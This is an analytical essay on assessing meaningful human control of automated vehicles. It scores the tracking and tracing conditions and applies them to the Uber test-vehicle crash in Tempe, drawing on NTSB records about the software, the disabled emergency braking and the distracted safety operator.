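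The shortest useful window is the last few seconds, when the vehicle's data are most detailed. In Tempe, this would be roughly the six seconds after the sensors first registered the pedestrian. This window shows whether the vehicle and the operator responded to her, but it leaves out almost everything that explains why they didn't.

A window covering the whole trip includes the operator's repeated glances down. It also fits Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's argument about what the car in the 2016 crash could have done earlier in response to an inattentive driver. But a longer window can make tracking look better than it was. A vehicle that has obeyed every traffic light on its route has responded to many reasons, and an assessor who averages over the trip could overlook the one that mattered most.

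Tracing usually requires examining a period of months or more before the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who discovers in an emergency that his aircraft's systems won't let him avoid a collision. He may be responsible if he could have checked this before the flight and didn't. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so the responsibility may lie further back with one of them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. The same reasoning leads from the operator in Tempe to the people who disabled the emergency braking and gave her a screen to monitor.

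The history of a crash has no natural starting point, and the evidence tends to get thinner further back. One reasonable rule is to judge tracking on the encounter, using the rest of the trip to explain it. Tracing would then go back to the decisions that determined what the vehicle and its supervisor could do that day. Evidence of understanding should date from before the crash, because a manager who grasped the danger only afterwards does not satisfy tracing for that trip.

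### Facts and findings

The assessor also has to separate what investigators recorded from what they concluded. A full NTSB report makes this easier by presenting the two separately. For example, investigators recorded that the test vehicle had been under computer control for 19 minutes, and the Board concluded from records that the operator's phone distracted her. If the assessor bases scores on that conclusion, the scores' agreement with the Board is not independent evidence that they are right.

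Some items are hard to classify as evidence or findings. NHTSA's estimate of how long the Williston driver could have seen the trailer is a calculation, but it doesn't state a cause, so it seems fair to use if the assessor labels it as an estimate. The NTSB's judgement that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to act belongs with the findings, so the assessor should work from the underlying times and distances instead.

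This separation is never complete. Investigators collect records partly because of what they already suspect, and the companies under investigation supply some of the evidence. If the file contains little about a company's managers, that may be because the investigators didn't look. The assessor will probably also know the official findings, which makes hindsight bias more likely.

A short evidence sheet keeps track of which records bear on which condition:

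| Record | Use for tracking | Use for tracing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | What the system detected and how it responded | When a person used the controls | Why the person did or didn't act |
| Video of the person in the seat | Whether the person responded to events | Where the person looked, and how often | What the person noticed or believed |
| Interviews | What people wanted the vehicle to do | What they say they understood and felt responsible for | How far memory or self-interest shaped the answers |
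| Manuals and warnings | Which situations the system was meant to handle | What the company knew and a user could have learned | Whether the user read or believed them |
| Design, training and policy records | Which reasons people built into the system | Who made a decision, and what they knew | Whether they accepted moral responsibility |
| Track tests | How the vehicle behaves in similar situations | What engineers could have known, if the tests came first | How closely the test matched the crash |

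The largest gap in the evidence is what a driver who died believed. The Williston driver raised his set speed shortly before impact, so he was alert enough to use the controls, but the log cannot show whether he thought the car would brake for a crossing truck. He may have satisfied the tracing condition if he knew that it might not brake and took the risk, but he did not satisfy it if he trusted the car completely.

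How much this gap matters depends on what the assessor means by "understanding". According to Kozlovski, the theory is deliberately vague about whether a person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. If the driver only needed to be in a position to understand the car, the manual and the car's warnings may be enough evidence. If he needed to actually understand it, the correct entry will often be "unknown" rather than "no", because a lack of evidence that he understood the car does not show that he misunderstood it.

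## Scoring tracking and tracing

After identifying the relevant people, reasons and evidence, an assessor must still judge how far the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. For tracing, Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a method called the evaluation cascade, which they credit to earlier work by Calvert and others in the Delft group. They expect mainly policymakers and engineers to use it. The cascade does not cover tracking, which needs its own procedure.

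### The evaluation cascade

The cascade has four aspects:

- A: operational control of the vehicle
- B: the involvement of a human agent
- C: that agent's ability to understand and use the system
- D: that agent's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

The assessor scores each agent on each aspect using a six-point Likert scale, which psychologists use in questionnaires to record how much of something people perceive. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give results "out of 5", which implies the scale runs from 0 to 5. The scores are subjective judgements. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say they aim to put some numbers on an otherwise qualitative assessment, and they describe the table as a compressed version that users can expand and refine.

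For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest score that any agent achieved, because if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed in that respect, however badly the others do. The assessor then works through the aspects from A to D, keeping the lower score at each step, so the final score for tracing is the lowest of the four. A high score on one aspect therefore can't compensate for a low score on another, such as when the vehicle drives well but no human is involved.

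Santoni de Sio and colleagues demonstrated the scoring on a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or the automation can drive. The scores were 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D, so the final score was 2 out of 5. They found it relatively easy to assess who had operational control. The low result came from C and D, the two aspects that correspond directly to the tracing condition.

The demonstration leaves two points unclear, the first being whether software counts as an agent for A. The written rule takes the highest score among "human agents", but the 5 in the demonstration belongs to the automation. If only people counted, a car driving itself would score 0 on A, the cascade would carry that 0 to the end, and no such car could satisfy tracing. That would contradict the theory, which allows people to have meaningful control without operating the vehicle. The sensible reading is that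 software counts for A. A is then 5 in all four fatal crashes, because software was steering in each, so it cannot distinguish between them.

It is also unclear whether the 2 for D is D's own score or was carried forward from C. If it was carried forward, the highest score on D could have been anything from 2 to 5, and the people involved might have had a strong sense of responsibility for a system they did not understand. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by publishing every agent's original scores with the result.

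### High scores from different people

The whole cascade reduces to one line:

```
cascade score = min(highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)
```

Here "highest C" means the highest score any agent achieved on C, and "min" means the lowest of the numbers in the brackets. In the demonstration, min(5, 4, 2, 2) = 2. Under this formula, the order of the aspects affects the step at which the score drops but not the final score.

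The formula also has an advantage over an average. Because it compares scores instead of adding them, the step from 1 to 2 doesn't need to be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The assessor still has to word the two scales so that a 2 for understanding is about as bad as a 2 for responsibility.

The objection that follows, and the alternative rule after it, are original analysis rather than part of the published method. Suppose that A and B are both 5, and that the assessor scores a driver and a designer like this:

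| | C: understanding | D: responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Designer | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest in the column | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The cascade score is min(5, 5, 5, 4) = 4. This seemingly good result combines the designer's 5 for understanding with the driver's 4 for responsibility, though neither of them scores above 2 on both measures.

Tracing requires one person who understands both what the automated system can do and their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) state this explicitly in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, as do *Meaningful human control* (2021) and Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who present the cascade.

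Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of this pattern, in which the carmaker understands its technology and the customer accepts responsibility for it. In the extreme case, the company's engineers would score 5 on C and 0 on D, and the customer would score 0 on C and 5 on D. The cascade would then give the maximum score to the theory's own example of a tracing failure.

The cascade does not seem to measure shared control, though a defender could argue that it does, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues allow several agents to be in control by fulfilling different criteria to different extents. The driver and the designer in the table do not share anything. The driver feels responsible but doesn't know when the car will need her. The designer does know, but feels little need to act. If the designer had explained the car's limits to her, her own score for understanding would have gone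 up.

### A stricter rule

The repair is to take the lowest score within each person before looking for the highest person:

```
stricter score = min(highest A, highest B, best person)

best person = the highest value, among all persons, of min(C, D)
```

In the example, the driver's lower score is 1 and the designer's is 2. The higher of these is 2, so the stricter score is min(5, 5, 2) = 2. A and B are not part of the calculation for each person because the person who satisfies tracing doesn't have to be the one operating the vehicle.

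The stricter score can never exceed the cascade score. To see why, take any person. The lower of their C and D scores is no higher than their C score, which is no higher than the highest C. By the same reasoning, it is no higher than the highest D. This is true of everyone, including the best person, so:

```
best person ≤ min(highest C, highest D)
```

Both rules then take the minimum of this part and the same scores for A and B, so the inequality still holds. The two results are equal exactly when at least one person scores at or above the cascade score on both C and D. They are always equal if the assessor considers only one person, so the choice of rule matters most when the system boundary is wide and the list of people is long.

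C can concern the particular limit that mattered in the crash and what a human supervisor could realistically do about it. A manager can know that a vehicle will not brake for a certain kind of obstacle, and that bored people are slow to react, without being able to read the code. If C required understanding every component, the stricter rule would have a serious problem, because engineers deliberately divide up knowledge of a modern car and perhaps nobody understands all of it. Under either rule, the score still depends on how much expertise tracing requires, a question Kozlovski raises.

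The stricter rule also handles missing evidence better. Under both rules, raising one person's score can never lower the result. An assessor who does not know a score can therefore calculate the result twice, with the lowest and highest values the evidence allows, and report the range. Suppose nobody knows what the driver in the table understood about the car, so her score on C could be anything from 0 to 5. The stricter score then lies between 2 and 4. The cascade score is 4 whatever the driver understood, because the designer already scores 5 on C.

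### A procedure for tracking

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe tracking as the ability of a system's behaviour to "covary" with people's reasons, which suggests a fairly plain test. For each reason on the list, the assessor asks whether the vehicle would have behaved differently had the reason been different. *CARE Drive* applies a similar test to driving models. For a crash, an assessor has to estimate the answer from design records, track tests and earlier trips. The procedure proposed here has four steps:

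1. State what the reason called for, such as slowing down for standing water.
2. Change the fact or aim behind the reason and leave everything else alone. In this case, imagine the same road dry.
3. Judge whether the vehicle and the person supervising it would have behaved differently, and whether the difference was in the right direction and came in time.
4. Repeat this with small changes to the situation, such as another speed or different light.

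In the earlier example of the inattentive driver and the standing water, the car would have held the same speed on a dry road, so it did not track her reason to slow down. It would have slowed for a slower car in front, so it did track her reason to keep a safe distance. The same car on the same trip can therefore deserve a high tracking score for one reason and a low one for another.

Step 2 also identifies accidental successes. A car that braked hard at every junction would avoid some collisions, but its braking would not depend on whether anyone was in the way.

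Scoring a company's policies takes more care, because engineers build them into the vehicle before the trip. Changing such a reason means imagining that the company had chosen another policy, in which case the vehicle would almost always have behaved differently. Designers' reasons will so tend to score high more or less automatically. A high score shows that the vehicle carried out the policy, but not that the policy gave enough weight to other people's reasons.

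The assessor shouldn't average the scores, because a vehicle that tracked four minor reasons but failed to respond to a person in the road would get a respectable average. Instead, the assessor should decide before scoring which reason weighed most in the encounter and use its score as the result. If several reasons weighed about equally, the assessor can use the lowest of their scores. The assessor should still record the other scores, since they help explain why the vehicle behaved as it did.

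In a fatal collision, the most important reason will usually be the reason not to hit what was ahead. A high score is still possible in principle, because a vehicle that braked as early and as hard as physics allowed would have tracked that reason and crashed anyway. In practice, the main question will be whether the score is low or middling, which depends on whether the vehicle never responds to that kind of obstacle or usually responds but did so too late on this occasion. We cannot tell which from the crash alone, so step 4 is needed.

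A high score should not require perfection either. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary findings that drivers' behaviour does not always match their intentions, and ask why automated systems should have to meet a condition that human drivers don't.

Some of the same researchers have also tried to express the two conditions in equations. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a model of a highly automated vehicle that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist, taking into account safety and arriving on time. The modellers had to make assumptions where they had little evidence, and they left out influences such as society's values because describing them mathematically would have been a huge task. An assessor of a single crash would have even less data, so equations would probably make the result look more exact without making it more accurate.

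### Measures that need living participants

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) measured meaningful human control from drivers' accounts of their experiences. They used 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, which also makes turns and navigates around obstacles. They left out four interviews in German to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99. The interviewers had not mentioned meaningful human control, so the researchers searched the transcripts for relevant passages.

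For tracking, the researchers looked at four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and a feature that steers the car back into its lane. They checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. For blind spot monitoring and the lane feature, more than 80% of the relevant passages were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings did worse. No passage showed a driver feeling positive about a feature that had not behaved as described.

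For tracing, Suryana and colleagues considered only the driver, because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. They assessed the driver's knowledge (staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel), capability (the ability to take corrective action) and moral awareness (maintaining responsibility for the car). Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and the results also depended on their confidence and on which of the two systems they were using.

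These criteria for tracing are weaker than the theory's. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel is following an instruction, but she might not know what kinds of obstacle her car fails to detect. Choosing the driver because Tesla assigns her responsibility also relies on the kind of statement that the 2020 assessment treated as evidence against manufacturers. The interviews provide little information about rare failures, because a driver whose car has never encountered a truck crossing its path has no such experience to report.

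The simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what drivers felt with what they did. Its 24 participants each drove one trial manually and eight with automation. In four of the automated trials, the driver and the software could both apply force to the steering wheel at once. In the other four, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. In every automated trial, the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. After each trial, the participants rated statements about control, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10.

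The more the driver and the software pulled against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. Participants felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to want something different, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped. The researchers treat these results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings, because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community.

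The study is also weak evidence of how people behave when they don't expect a failure. The researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, the automation failed in every trial that used it, and each trial lasted less than two minutes. The drivers in the fatal crashes had much less reason to expect a failure at any given moment.

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that contains both studies, concludes that data on driving behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. If this is right, an assessor can use a vehicle's log to help score tracking but needs other records to score tracing. A driver's failure to brake would not be enough to justify a low score on understanding,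 although the 2020 assessment relied partly on that inference.

Several of the criteria can still be applied to crash records. An assessor can compare what the vehicle did with what the manufacturer said it would do, as Suryana and colleagues did with the safety features. But this comparison reveals what the designers intended, and a car can behave as the manual describes yet fail to respond to a strong reason to stop. Logs may also show whether the driver was holding the wheel and how she responded to warnings. Her capability depends partly on how much time she had, which investigators can often calculate, and on whether she had intervened successfully before.

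Feelings of safety, trust and responsibility mostly cannot be measured after a fatal crash. The only evidence is what the driver told someone or, if the driver survived, says in an interview. Memory and self-interest can make an interview after a death unreliable. The measure of conflict on the steering wheel could even be misleading. A driver who does nothing before a crash applies no force against the automation, so the logged conflict would be zero, just as it would be if the driver agreed with what the automation was doing.

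### Verbal anchors for the scores

Two assessors can use the same number to mean different things, so each part of the scale needs a description. The anchors below are a proposal for the worked cases and are not the original cascade's wording. They divide the scale into low (0–1), middle (2–3) and high (4–5):

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, for one reason | The system would have behaved the same without the reason, or responded in the wrong direction | The system responded too late or too weakly, or responds only in some similar situations | The system responded suitably and in time, and does so in most similar situations |
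| C: understanding | The person was unaware of the limit that mattered, or believed the system could handle it | The person knew the system could fail, but not in this way, or misjudged how well people could intervene | The person knew this kind of failure could happen, and what people could and could not do about it |
| D: responsibility | The person treated harm from the system as somebody else's concern | The person accepted responsibility in general or on paper, but did little about it | The person recognised that they would be answerable for such harm and acted on this before the crash |

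A is 5 whenever a person or the software was operating the vehicle. B is low if nobody could influence the vehicle, moderate if people could influence it only before the trip, and high if someone could intervene during the trip. A person sat at the controls in all four fatal crashes, so B is high in each, and the tracing result depends on C and D.

In the low and high bands, the assessor can use the outer number (0 or 5) for clear cases and the inner number (1 or 4) for doubtful ones. In the middle band, 2 is for cases closer to low and 3 for those closer to high. A 5 does not mean perfect control. A proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation states that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

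A licence and years of ordinary driving are weak evidence that a driver scores high on C. Heikoop and colleagues counted the behaviours expected of a newly licensed driver, based on European driving tests, traffic rules and advanced courses. They estimated that partial automation reduces the number of routine skills from 128 to 114 but raises the number of behaviours needed to reason through unfamiliar situations from 65 to 81. These figures are rough and partly based on the researchers' own inferences, but they suggest that supervising a partially automated car requires some knowledge that ordinary driving does not teach.

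She may also have had nobody to teach her. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand their cars' assistance systems. An assessor cannot score a particular driver or manager from this general observation, but it is a reason to ask who was responsible for the teaching and to score that person too.

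On D, a signature or a click to accept terms should earn a middle score at most, because people accept terms without thinking about them. The same goes for a company's written safety policy if its managers did little to carry it out. Evidence for a high score would be something a person did before the crash despite the sacrifice or inconvenience, such as delaying a test because the supervision was inadequate.

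The anchors describe what a person actually understood. An assessor can report a range to also cover the looser standard of being in a position to understand. If a driver owned an accurate manual and there is no sign of whether she read it, her score on C might run from 0, if she believed the car could handle anything, to 4, if she had learned what the manual could teach her. If the records show that she never opened it, her actual understanding might be a 1, and the 4 would apply only under the looser standard. The assessor should report these two results separately because the disagreement would be about what the theory requires, which more evidence about the driver would not settle.

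## The Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe

The Tempe crash is a good first case because the records cover both the vehicle and the person supervising it. The vehicle logged what its sensors detected and how it responded, a camera filmed the operator, and investigators interviewed her. The NTSB set out this evidence in its final report, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked.

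Both correct the preliminary report that Calvert and colleagues relied on when they concluded that nobody was in control. Uber had restricted its system's emergency braking but not removed it. The system could also sound an alert, though it did so only 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The last six seconds

The vehicle was driving itself north along Mill Avenue on an 11.2-mile test loop. Street lights lit the dry road, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The pedestrian was pushing her bicycle across from the left, at a point with no crosswalk. The vehicle's log, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

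| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
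| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the vehicle's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Alert sounds and software plans to slow down |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

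Radar detected the pedestrian first, from about 350 feet away. The later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labeled unknown objects "other."

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and started tracking it afresh. The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly stopped using the positions that would have shown this.

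The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Uber later changed both features and ran the crash data through newer software. According to the company, that version would have recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result comes from Uber's simulation of its own product, though it fits the NTSB's account of what went wrong.

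The vehicle slowed from 44.8 to 39.0 mph before the collision because the software had already planned to slow for a right turn at the next intersection. Any braking for the pedestrian could only have started in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not tell whether it had started before the operator took the wheel.

### The delay and the disabled Volvo system

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the vehicle could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second if she had noticed the danger, but the software did not alert her. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme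 manoeuvres.

If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Even without the one-second delay in braking, the vehicle probably could not have stopped in time. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the vehicle needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed, but the vehicle could have stopped within its braking limits only if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path earlier.

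The Volvo also had factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the braking system could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The vehicle missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard car of the same model avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before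 hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and left the Volvo system on.

### The safety driver's attention

The operator put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before leaving the garage. The phone was out of the camera's view there, but the camera recorded where she looked. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., including all 39 minutes on public roads.

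NTSB investigators found that the operator spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came during the first loop, on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The last one began about six seconds before impact, so she was looking away for almost the whole period covered by the table. She looked up about one second before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

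The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was using the tablet on the dashboard. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for more than 19 minutes.

The same log shows that she could take control when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That alert was routine, not an emergency, but her response time suggests that a warning 0.2 seconds before impact was of little use to her.

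The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the automation on. Uber's closed-course training used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and trainees learned about the system's limits. The company told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

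### The company's record

When the safety driver began training, Uber put two people in each vehicle. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber switched to one person per vehicle, who did both jobs. It said that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and that the change let it run more vehicles.

Uber banned operators from using phones. It explained the rule in the first week of training and printed it in a booklet, but did not ask operators to sign it separately. Breaking the rule was among the most serious offences, and the stated penalty was dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators on video who had broken the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. People at the company therefore knew before the crash that some operators used their phones on the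 road. During the same period, the company was reducing the number of people in each vehicle.

A camera faced every operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Uber kept no count of these reviews. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and none of her colleagues had reported her.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety. The head of operations managed safety alongside other duties and had no experience in safety management.

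Uber's software had no provision for people who crossed away from a crosswalk, even though operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers and Uber trained them for it. Uber's vehicles had covered this route about 50,000 times. The company's earlier crashes gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents another vehicle had hit the test vehicle.

### Tracking, reason by reason

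The scores for Tempe are an original illustration of the method, not published results. Someone else could defend different numbers from the same records. For tracking, they are:

| Reason | Score (0–5) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit the person in the road | 1–2 | Almost no response before impact |
| Take due care to avoid pedestrians, as Arizona law requires of drivers | 1–2 | Called for the same response |
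| Avoid needless hard braking | 4–5 | The software held back braking as designed |
| Follow the route within the speed limit | 5 | The vehicle sped up when the limit rose and slowed for its turn |
| Obey the operator's controls | 5 | The system disengaged as soon as she steered |

For most of the 5.6 seconds, the vehicle did exactly what it would have done on the same road without the pedestrian, staying in its lane at about 44 mph and then slowing for the turn. Her presence led only to a steering plan that stopped working within 0.3 seconds, an alert, and a late turn of the wheel. This is close to no response, which supports a score of 1 for the first reason.

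The argument for a score of 2 depends on how the system might have performed in similar situations. The software could predict a crossing if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian. The operator was also part of the system, and she looked away from the console for about two-thirds of the trip, so she might have reacted to a pedestrian who appeared at another moment. A higher score would be hard to justify because the NTSB gives no test results showing how often the software handled pedestrians correctly.

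The high scores mean that the vehicle did what its engineers and operator told it to do. Avoiding false alarms could also count as a safety reason, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. But even if the assessor gave the two reasons equal weight, tracking would still score 1–2, because the rule is to take the lowest score.

### Tracing, person by person

In the next table, C stands for understanding and D for responsibility. "Developer", "manager" and "Arizona official" each refer to the best-placed person in that role, as far as we can judge from the evidence.

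| | C | D | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 2–4 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Developer | 3–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Manager | 2–4 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Arizona official | 0–2 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Highest in the column | 3–4 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

The safety driver's training supports a score as high as 4 for understanding. She had learned about the system's limits, and jaywalkers were a familiar hazard. A 2 would be right if she thought short glances at the road were enough, or if nobody had told her that the vehicle would hold back braking without warning her. On responsibility, she inspected the vehicle before the trip and took over when it alerted her, which suggests she accepted the role in general. But she played a television show throughout the trip, when her main task was to watch the road. This strongly suggests that she didn't act on her responsibility, though it is weak evidence of what she believed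 about it.

The developers scored here are the engineers who designed the software's predictions and braking. They must have known about the braking limits, because they chose them and expected the operator to step in. It is less clear whether they knew how often the software would reclassify a person with a bicycle, or how badly people monitor automation. Their responsibility could be scored as 3, because Uber restricted the conditions for testing, for example by excluding highways and heavy rain, or as 1, because the design left the hardest emergencies to the operator. The NTSB's account does not include what any particular engineer felt answerable for.

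Uber's managers knew that the system could fail and that operators sometimes broke the phone rule. One of them may also have understood that even conscientious people lose attention, since the hovering hands were meant to keep operators vigilant. But they may instead have treated phone use only as misconduct by a few individuals. They score at least a 2 for responsibility because they trained operators and dismissed some offenders, but not a 4, because they rarely checked the video and they removed the second operator without adding another safeguard.

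Arizona's officials had very little information about Uber's system. A 2015 order required only that someone be able to direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing vehicles with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator on board, so it submitted nothing. The officials evidently knew that automation might need a human, so they can score up to 2 for understanding. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, too late to count as evidence of responsibility for this trip.

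With A (operational control) and B (human involvement) both at 5, the two scoring rules give:

```
cascade score  = min(5, 5, 3–4, 2–3) = 2–3
stricter score = min(5, 5, 2–3)      = 2–3
```

The ranges are the same because the people at Uber score lower on responsibility than on understanding, and because one manager might have had both a 3 for responsibility and enough understanding to match it. The two rules can still give different scores within those ranges. Suppose the best developer scored 4 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the best manager scored 2 and 3. The cascade score would be 3, because it combines the developer's understanding with the manager's responsibility. The stricter score would be 2. These scores are plausible for a company where engineers knew how the vehicle braked and managers dealt with the operators.

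A result of 2–3 is less severe than the "no" in the 2020 assessment, mostly because it includes the managers. But the evidence still does not show that anyone clearly satisfied the tracing condition.

### The NTSB's conclusions

The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

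| | Scores | NTSB findings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Understanding 2–4, responsibility 1–2 | Her distraction kept her from seeing the pedestrian in time; her knowledge of the system was not a factor |
| Company policy | Managers' understanding 2–4, responsibility 2–3 | Uber rarely checked on operators, and removing the second one made this worse |
| Automation design | Tracking 1–2; developers' understanding 3–4, responsibility 1–3 | Uber did not manage the software's limits adequately; the braking design and the loss of the Volvo system increased the risk |

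Neither the scores nor the NTSB's findings identify ignorance of the system as the safety driver's main problem. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the scores are based on the same glances, streaming records and training history that the NTSB used. The two differ over her importance. The NTSB put her first because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. In the tracing table, she is only one of several people who might have satisfied the condition, and her low score would not have mattered if someone else had scored high.

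On company policy, the NTSB mainly describes what Uber lacked, such as a safety plan, a safety division and regular checks, while an assessor of tracing looks for a person. The missing safety manager is relevant to both, because that person's job would have been to know both how the software failed and how operators behaved. Hiring one would have given the assessor an obvious candidate, but would not have guaranteed a high score.

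The largest difference concerns automation design. The tracking score is low mainly because of the software, but the Board's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian. The statement addresses the design only indirectly, through Uber's poor risk assessment. The Board reasoned that anyone testing an unfinished system should expect it to fail, so the danger depends on the other safeguards.

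This is a good argument, and it affects how to read the tracking score. A low score for the whole system is more informative than a low score for the software alone, which would be unsurprising in almost any early test vehicle. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator. Each decision made the vehicle's response to a pedestrian depend more on one person's attention.

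### Incapacity and distraction

If Calvert and colleagues are right about monitoring, Uber gave the operator a task that hardly anyone could do well. But the NTSB found that she was looking at her phone, so her failure to see the pedestrian is no evidence of what she could have done if she had been watching the road.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Until 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was leaving a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. When it reached the straight road, it was about 243 feet from the point of impact, and the pedestrian had just entered the next lane. Police tests showed that the vehicle could brake at an average of 0.92 g there. The NTSB calculated that the operator could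 have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight road, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection.

The estimate seems cautious. Braking at 0.92 g, a vehicle travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance the test vehicle covered in a little over a second. Even allowing some time for the brakes to engage, an operator could have started braking later than the Board assumed.

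However, this only shows what an attentive operator could have done, not how likely an operator in this job was to be attentive. The Board was pessimistic about that. It called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. A more reliable system can therefore make its operator worse at supervising it. The Board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, its chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee much the same about drivers of partially automated cars.

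The NTSB and the Delft researchers agree that people are bad at monitoring automation, and the NTSB treats the operator's phone use as an example of this. They still disagree about whether this general weakness explains the operator's behaviour.

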